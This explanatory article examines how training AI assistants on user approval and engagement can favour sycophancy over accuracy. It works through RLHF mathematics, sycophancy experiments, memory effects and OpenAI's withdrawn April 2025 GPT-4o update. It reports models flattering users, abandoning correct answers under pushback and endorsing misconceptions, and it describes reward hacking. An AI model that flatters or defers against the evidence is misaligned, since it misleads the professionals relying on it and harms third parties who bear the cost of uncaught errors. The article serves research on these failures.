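# Engagement optimisation versus accuracy and trust in AI assistants used in professional work

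## What does it mean to optimise an assistant for engagement, and why is professional work different?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People use them at home and for paid work, such as drafting contracts, reading medical literature, writing code and checking a colleague's figures. The companies that make them keep producing candidate versions and need a way to tell which is better. They can look at how users rate replies and whether users return, and they can also check the work itself, for example whether the code ran or the forecast proved right. Optimising an assistant for engagement means training it, or choosing among versions of it, by how much people use it. Companies often optimise for users' ratings as well, and both practices can favour a version whose work later turns out to be worse.

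### Engagement, approval, accuracy and trust

Engagement is how much and how often people use an assistant. Companies measure it in active days, return visits, messages sent or time spent. Approval is a user's immediate favourable judgement of a reply, expressed, for example, by giving it a thumbs-up or a high satisfaction score, or by preferring it to another reply. Accuracy is whether the assistant's statements and work are correct by a standard independent of the user's opinion.

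Each of these can change without the others. ProductZine's *そのAI機能は「使われている」だけかもしれない* ("That AI feature may merely be 'in use'"), a Japanese trade article, points out that falling engagement can mean people reach their goal in fewer steps, while a user who repeatedly retypes the same request looks active but is failing.

People can rate an assistant as less helpful even when the way they use it improves their work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 knowledge workers each wrote two briefs with an assistant's help. For the first brief, one group used an interface that made them state their goals and break the task into parts before the assistant drafted anything, while the other group used an ordinary chat window. The group with the extra steps wrote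 better first briefs and kept a smaller lead on the second, when neither group had those steps. Yet they rated the assistant less helpful, felt less in control of it and reported more mental effort, so a company that chose between the interfaces on helpfulness ratings alone would have rejected the one that led to better briefs. The gain in quality was modest (about 0.3 standard deviations on the first brief, as scored by a language model), though human raters who read 107 of the briefs also favoured that group.

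Trust needs more care, because more of it is not always better. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) starts from a "contract", a specific thing that a person expects the system to do. The person trusts the system if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it may not. Their trust is warranted if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. One test is to imagine making the system worse at the task. If that could not change the person's trust, the trust rests on something else, perhaps the assistant's tone. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when someone relies on a good tool for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

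In daily work, warranted trust means relying on an assistant where it is reliable and checking or rejecting its output where it is not. Over-reliance is accepting the output when it is wrong. Faults that contribute to over-reliance include sycophancy and overconfidence. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or deferring to the user when the evidence does not support it. Overconfidence is believing an answer, or one's own performance, to be better than it is. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct, so when a well-calibrated assistant states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time.

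### How a company makes an assistant and chooses a version

Training an assistant begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT is then fine-tuned on example answers written by people or existing models, and after that trained with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules of conduct, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the assistant behaves.

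Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant using scores based on human preferences. People cannot rate every reply produced in training, so the company trains a reward model to predict which reply people would prefer and uses its scores instead. The assistant may then find ways to raise its score that do not serve the score's purpose, a problem known as reward hacking.

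The company then decides whether to release the resulting model. OpenAI runs offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model before any user sees it. Staff try the model by hand, and others check it for safety. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their behaviour. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

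User behaviour can enter at almost all of these stages after pre-training, and it can serve directly as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, and added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on hearts drew 28% more of them in an A/B test, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests. The reward model could also work as an offline test. Across ten other versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the measured change in heart reactions.

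User behaviour can also decide which versions reach an A/B test. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, also at Meta, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. They ran candidate versions on a fixed set of past conversations, scored the replies, and converted the scores into a forecast of the A/B result. Across 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the forecast never pointed in the opposite direction to a clear result. Meta uses it to choose which checkpoints (versions saved during training) and system prompts (an assistant's standing instructions) to test. Engagement can therefore shape an assistant even if no one trains on it, because versions that score badly may never reach a user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a return within six hours counts the same whether the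 assistant solved the person's problem or left them to try again. They leave the launch decision to randomised experiments and human review.

User signals do not have to conflict with accuracy. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims, by OpenAI's count, in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Users pointed out possible mistakes, and OpenAI then measured accuracy directly. A thumbs-up in an A/B test is not followed by such a check, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 as too sycophantic had done well in its A/B test.

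### A forecast with an error in it

Suppose an analyst at a food wholesaler forecasts next month's sales of one product at 12,000 cases, with 10,000 from the usual trend and 2,000 from a supermarket promotion. But the trend figure already includes the promotion, so the total should be 10,000. The analyst is due to present the forecast that afternoon and asks an assistant to review it.

One version of the assistant replies that the forecast is clear and well structured, and suggests adding a chart. Another replies that the forecast counts the promotion twice, so the total is 2,000 cases too high. The praise requires no rework and gets a thumbs-up. The correction means an hour of rework, say £50 of paid time, and perhaps an awkward conversation with a manager. Many analysts would be grateful for the correction, but others wouldn't rate it, and a few who were sure of their figures would give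 it a thumbs-down. Over thousands of such exchanges, the praise could easily get better ratings.

A month later the wholesaler has to sell 2,000 cases at £5 that it bought at £15, a loss of £20,000. The loss appears in the wholesaler's accounts but not in the assistant company's records. The conversation closed weeks ago, and the analyst may well blame the market. In the Meta programme that Li and colleagues describe, an A/B test takes seven days to produce a result, so even a careful experimenter would have made the decision before the stock arrived.

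A critical reply can also be wrong. An assistant that reports a double count where none exists wastes the hour and spoils a sound forecast. The analyst asked for a review because they could not be sure of the figures on their own, so their rating is weak evidence about whether the review was right.

### The older argument from recommender systems

Feeds and video sites had a version of this problem long before chatbots did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. With a bowl of salad, refilling would be fine. A host who judges only by what the guest ate cannot tell the two cases apart. A platform that infers preferences from clicks and viewing time has the same problem, even if it sincerely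 wants its users to be happy.

In their model, each user has two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. "System 2" looks ahead, decides whether to open the platform at all, and regains control only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. Let q be the chance, after each item, that system 2 still has something to gain from another, and p the chance that an item appeals to system 1. The user wants 1/(1−q) items on average but consumes 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p).

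Suppose q is 0.8, so the user wants five items, each worth 2 units, and each item consumed takes time that would be worth 1 unit elsewhere. When p is 0.5, the average session runs to six items and leaves the user 4 units better off. If p rises to 0.8, the average session grows to nine items but the benefit falls to 1 unit. A platform that judged itself by session length would count this as an improvement. At a p of 0.9, the session would last 14 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so system 2 stops opening the app.

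Higher engagement can be a sign that users are benefiting. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users are better off if sessions lengthen because q rises. Some field evidence points the same way. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers better off than a uniform bestseller list. Whether users benefit depends on why use went up. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many people choose to come back as well as how long they stay, since system 2 makes the decision to come back.

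In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) recount how recommender systems moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value", which in practice mostly meant retention. They report that this often failed to address harms such as addiction, or even made them worse. They see the same short-term focus in RLHF, which relies largely on people judging single replies as they read them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) applies the two-system model to assistants more formally. Its algorithm maximises engagement, but the framework also covers a language model that maximises human approval.

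The analogy is limited because someone scrolling a feed has no particular finishing point, whereas someone checking a forecast wants to be done and usually finds long sessions a nuisance. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) accordingly treats less time in the product as often a sign of success. A deeper difference is that the guest who ate too many chips knows it on reflection, while the analyst whose forecast was praised may find nothing to regret, because they lack information rather than self-control. This weakens the remedy of counting return visits, since the analyst may make a deliberate, System 2 decision to go back to an assistant whose mistakes they have not yet discovered.

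### What changes when the work is professional

Errors at work often harm someone outside the conversation. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) formalises the medical case. A commercial chatbot looks for the answer A to a question Q that maximises the user's expected utility, E[S(A, Q)], whereas a doctor looks for the treatment that maximises the patient's. Because the two objectives serve different people, solving the chatbot's problem does not solve the doctor's. A system built to please whoever asks may give a clinician and an insurance agent different recommendations for the same patient.

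In the wholesaler's case, an hour's check costs £50 and an error costs £20,000, so the check is worth making whenever it has better than a 1 in 400 chance of catching such an error. But the analyst has to find the hour, while the employer pays for any error that is missed, so an analyst with a deadline may reasonably prefer an assistant whose answers seem to need no checking.

The buyer is also often not the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, distinguishes "operators", the businesses that build Claude into a product, from the users who type to it, and says the two can be different parties. A hospital that pays for an assistant may care most about errors, while its doctors care about getting through the afternoon's work. A popularity score among the doctors would measure only how well the assistant meets the doctors'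 need.

Some professional work, however, can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. It is possible to verify whether code passes its tests, whether accounts balance and whether a cited case exists. Companies can train and test assistants on these checks, which are more objective than approval, although they also use behavioural measures for coding tools, such as the acceptance rate, the share of an assistant's suggestions that users accept. There is no such quick check for a legal strategy or a market forecast.

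Most of the signals also come from outside professional work. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that over 70% of messages were unrelated to work in mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, and that the hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, often as a friendly way to end a chat. An assistant tuned on such reactions learns mainly from personal use, but accountants and other professionals get the same assistant.

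### The case that engagement and quality go together

Companies reply, with some reason, that people go back to tools that work. OpenAI reasons that someone whom ChatGPT "genuinely helps" will want it to do more and will subscribe long term, so it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, it reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and attributes the growth partly to research and better products. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the "real positive value" they bring. Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of thumbs-up was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 5% higher odds of still being active in their second week. This links approval to retention but does not show whether the replies were correct.

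Engagement also matters for accuracy, because an assistant can't prevent errors once people have switched it off. *When not to help* (Steyvers, 2025) models an assistant that must decide when to give advice. Too many interruptions, or redundant ones, drive people away, so the assistant estimates how well the person would do alone and weighs the likely improvement against the risk of losing their attention. On this view, the assistant should withhold some correct advice so that the user is still listening when advice matters more.

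The strength of the companies' argument depends on whether users find out when the assistant was wrong. A programmer whose code crashes knows within minutes and can try a rival product the same day. The wholesaler's analyst finds out about the error a month later, if at all, and until then every return visit counts in the assistant's favour.

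## How does optimising for approval pull an assistant away from accuracy?

During training, a rater could also be asked to choose between the two replies to the wholesaler's analyst, one praising the forecast and the other pointing out the double count. If raters choose praise slightly more often than correction, training can produce an assistant that praises nearly every time. The mathematics of this step is fairly simple, but researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in current models it explains, because models already agree too readily before preference training.

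### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

The researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human judgements could favour replies that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

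To test whether human ratings encourage assistants to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being picked. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. The effects were small, with no single feature changing that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be picked, so being false counted against a reply even when it matched the user's beliefs.

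The same team also tested agreement against truth with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception with a reply that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the user's error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. The endorsements were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

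More recent data suggest that people's preference for agreement varies with the dataset and the situation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far replies in three preference datasets validated the user. In the Anthropic data, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly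 favoured the less agreeable one.

This weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery, but a reward model may still learn to favour agreement. If most of the claims in a dataset are correct, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may then score agreement highly even when a claim is wrong. Professionals are usually right about their own field, so a reward model trained on their ratings could easily do the same.

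### From a preference to a reward

Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and treats a comparison as a contest between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability P that raters prefer A depends only on the difference between the scores. Solving the formula for this difference gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that they prefer A. If raters prefer A half the time, the difference is zero. If they prefer A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

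Training the assistant on these scores alone would encourage reward hacking, so companies subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the replies have moved from the starting model's. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the starting model and limits how strongly it is optimised for the scores.

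At the best possible solution, shifting a sliver of probability from one reply to another must gain nothing. That requires reward − β ln(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every reply, which rearranges to:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a user hints at a wrong answer, and the assistant can either agree or give the correct answer. Before preference training, it agrees 30% of the time, so the odds of the wrong answer are 3 to 7, or 0.43. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.405 / 0.5), or 2.25. This raises them to 0.96, so the assistant now gives the wrong answer about 49% of the time.

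| β | Odds of the wrong answer multiplied by | Probability of the agreeable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% |

At β = 0.1 the assistant gives the wrong answer 96% of the time, although four raters in ten would have preferred the correct one. This happens because training pushes the assistant towards the highest-scoring answer rather than reproducing the raters' proportions. The same effect can also improve accuracy. If raters had preferred the correct answer 60% of the time, the same training would have cut wrong answers to under 1%.

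The result also depends on how likely the wrong answer was at the start. An assistant that initially gave the wrong answer 1% of the time would give it only 2% of the time at β = 0.5, but 37% of the time at β = 0.1.

The toy case is much simpler than real training. A real assistant can write countless replies, including a tactful correction that raters might prefer to both of these. Its reward model has to score prompts it has never seen, so a habit learned from one kind of question can spread to others. Companies combine several rewards, some of which measure correctness directly, and they stop training before it reaches the formula's optimum. The 60% is also an assumption. With 56%, the highest figure Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, the wrong answer would reach 83% at β = 0.1.

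### When does preference training increase sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this reasoning to any number of replies. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and define sycophancy as the probability that the assistant endorses it. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation. The formulas below keep the convention used above.)

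Their starting theorem gives the exact change in any behaviour at the optimum. The change equals the covariance, under the starting model, between the behaviour and exp(reward / β), divided by the average of exp(reward / β). For a reply that either agrees or corrects, this becomes:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing replies before training, m₁ is the average of exp(reward / β) among agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average among correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. In the toy case, with β = 0.5 and the correct answer's reward set to zero, m₁ is 2.25, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.375. Training therefore raises the wrong answer's share of replies by 19 points, from 30% to 49%.

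Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak optimisation, this means that agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the few best-scoring replies dominate, which can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and one in ten, the excellent ones, have a reward of 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimisation (β = 5) makes the assistant agree more. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), the excellent corrections carry enough weight to make it agree less, so more optimisation does not always increase sycophancy.

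Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Their measure is the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairings. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, a positive average means that agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. If nine in ten of them win 60% of the time and the tenth wins 1% of the time, they win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than that of correcting replies.

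Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but another theorem covers imperfect fits. Let ε be the average error in the modelled probabilities, and suppose all the true and modelled probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then agreement has the higher average reward whenever the raters' average log-odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). If δ is 0.1 and the average error is 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, which is below the toy case's 0.405. If the average error is 5 points, the threshold is 0.56, and the theorem no longer guarantees the result for the toy case.

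Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person is most likely to hold the mistaken belief. If they are right, signals from users, such as the thumbs-up that OpenAI has used as a reward, carry more risk than ratings from independent annotators. For example, the wholesaler's analyst, who doesn't know about the double count, would be rating a review of their own forecast.

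A reward model can have a similar effect without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N replies and the user sees the one with the highest score. In the toy case, the agreeable answer wins whenever it appears among them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% with four replies. The size of the raters' preference no longer matters, because a reward model that scored the agreeable answer only slightly higher would produce the same 76%.

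### What the experiments found, and a proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with an added user's mistaken belief or challenge to the assistant's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. They scored the replies with three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

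The paper stresses how often the reward models favoured agreement, but they favoured correction on most prompts. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. They also found that one fine-tuned model was less sycophantic than a version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. The instructions to agree may have made responses more encouraging, so warmth could account for part of the measured gap in reward scores.

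The paper also derives a correction, the smallest change to the trained assistant that stops preference training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The penalty is β ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the toy case, the penalty is 0.405, which equals the advantage that raters gave the agreeable answer, and the wrong answer goes back to 30%.

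Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement requires an automatic detector of agreement and a set of training prompts where the company knows the user is wrong. Agreement can be implicit, as when a reply accepts a faulty premise without comment. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may therefore learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

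They also see their results as a reason to rely less on human raters and more on written rules or AI judges. Work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives grounds for caution about that. They had a language model write marking criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model against each set of criteria, and against a set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained away from them. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing. However, the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen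 values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The result shows that AI judges can reward agreement, but gives little indication of how often they do.

### The evidence that sycophancy starts earlier

Shapira and colleagues measure change from a starting model, which may already be sycophantic. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but were already present when that training began. They also found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three forms they measured.

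Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined the earlier stages systematically. They used three small model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published a checkpoint from each stage of training along with most of the data. They scored the checkpoints on three benchmarks:

- SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question after the user objects.
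- The Perez benchmark gives the model a user's background and opinions, and counts how often it sides with the user. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as accepting a dubious premise or avoiding direct guidance.

The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Benchmark | Model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned on examples | Preference-trained | Final |
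|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
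| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. On SycEval, the benchmark closest to professional fact-checking, preference training made two of the three models less sycophantic. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez benchmark, came from a later training stage that rewards answers an automatic check can verify. Training for correctness on some tasks evidently doesn't stop a model from siding with users' opinions on others.

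To look for a cause of sycophancy in the training data, Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each dataset evoked it. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all fine-tuning sets. However, the number of examples is an imperfect measure of a dataset's influence, because in preference training models learn from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected reply. In all three families the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones, which fits the older claim that preference data favour agreement.

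The percentages also understate the effect of preference training on models that already agree most of the time. Tülu 3's Perez score rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, which looks modest. In the toy case at β = 0.5, training multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.25, enough to raise a model from 30% to 49%. The same multiplication would raise 84.8% only to 92.6%, close to what Yang and colleagues measured. This can't explain the cases in which the score fell.

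*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about one of the same models. It reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled during preference training, on a different test from the one Yang and colleagues used. Human raters are unlikely to be the cause, since most of the data involved no human choice. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, OLMo 3's developers built most of the pairs by treating a strong model's reply as preferred and a much weaker model's reply as rejected. Searches of those pairs found almost no visible sycophancy, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. In tests with 15 different pairings of strong and weak models, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* found that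 the trained model's sycophancy tracked how much more sycophantic the preferred model was than the rejected one. A model may therefore pick up the habit from text that looks neutral.

OLMo 3 is hard to use as evidence for or against the claim that optimising for approval reduces accuracy, because its preference stage tests a training method more than it tests human approval.

### Do the two papers conflict?

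Shapira and colleagues study when preference training makes a model more sycophantic, while Yang and colleagues study which stage accounts for most of the sycophancy in the finished model. The two papers could both be right about the same assistant. In the toy case at β = 0.5, preference training raises the probability of the wrong answer from 30% to 49%, so 30 of those 49 points were there before it began. The theory also predicts that agreement will fall wherever raters reward correction, and the public reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tried.

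The two papers differ more over the remedy. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose would only hold a model to its starting level of sycophancy. If Yang and colleagues are right, that starting level is most of the problem, and developers need to change their fine-tuning examples.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating sycophancy as one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and separated deference to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from giving way after an objection. Every pre-trained model already deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's claim moved the answer more than an unreliable person's did. When the user objected only by expressing doubt, pre-trained models largely kept their answers, while every later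 checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its pre-trained version. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

The analyst could meet both kinds, first by presenting the 12,000-case forecast as correct and then by disputing the assistant's correction. Yao and colleagues' findings suggest that the assistant would have learned after pre-training to give way in the dispute, though not necessarily from human preferences, because some of their later checkpoints had only been fine-tuned on examples. Their result also seems at odds with the high SycEval scores of the pre-trained models in the table, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to made-up justifications and citations, and had a language model judge the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a brief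 objection and multiple-choice questions.

### Can small open models speak for commercial ones?

Yang and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. They also note that much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training. A small model fine-tuned on this data could therefore pick up sycophancy that the commercial models had learned from human approval. As a preliminary check, they scored a dataset of human preferences for signs of sycophancy and found less than in the fine-tuning data, but one dataset is not enough to establish where the commercial models' sycophancy came from.

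The open recipes also lack the signals that most resemble engagement. None of the three families was trained on thumbs-up ratings from its own users, as ChatGPT has been, or on heart reactions, as Meta's experimental chatbot was. The best direct evidence from a commercial pipeline is still the 2023 Claude 2 experiment, in which the model was sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning and some forms of sycophancy then increased. Commercial assistants probably also acquire some of their sycophancy before preference training. How much more they acquire from training on approval probably varies by company, depending on who rates the responses and how much weight the company gives their ratings.

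### Memory can add agreement after training

A company can also change how much an assistant agrees with users without retraining it. Many assistants now keep a profile of each user, built from earlier conversations, and add it to the text the model reads before it answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and a chatbot, about 90 queries per student, for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study from MIT and Penn State. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it suggested no fault on the user's part.

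With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 36% of the time. Adding a memory profile raised those rates by 45 and 33 percentage points. GPT 4.1 Mini's rate rose 16 points from 73%, while GPT 5.1's did not change significantly. Full conversations had a much smaller effect on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, between 2 and 12 points. Llama 4 Scout's rate, however, rose 25 points with conversations and did not change significantly with profiles. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user.

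Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages containing claims they had labelled for validity, and counted a reply as a failure only if it went along with a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Every model got worse, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other user made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the failure rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no personalisation.

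The evidence conflicts on whether length alone makes models more agreeable. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated text containing nothing about the user made three models more agreeable. In the Meta test, however, a long conversation about maths, science and coding made models slightly less agreeable. Both teams built their own profiles because companies do not reveal how their memory features work. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the researchers suggest letting users turn personalisation down in long conversations.

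Neither team tested professional tasks such as reviewing a forecast. A work profile that recorded "wants errors pointed out" might well help. Without a profile, the 14 models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement and 34% from users who did not. An analyst who is sure of the figures and in a hurry to present them would probably not seem open to disagreement.

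## What happened when companies let approval and engagement choose the model?

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in an A/B test liked the new version, so OpenAI released it, but started withdrawing it four days after the rollout began. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and journalists later interviewed people who had worked there. Meta has since described how it trained a social chatbot for engagement over 15 versions, one of which failed in its A/B test.

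### How OpenAI came to release the update

By spring 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. OpenAI's longer account, published on 2 May, lists better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data among the changes in the April update.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI chose the final version of a model. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH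 and were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI, although researchers had questioned its relevance when the product team began tracking usage closely in 2023.

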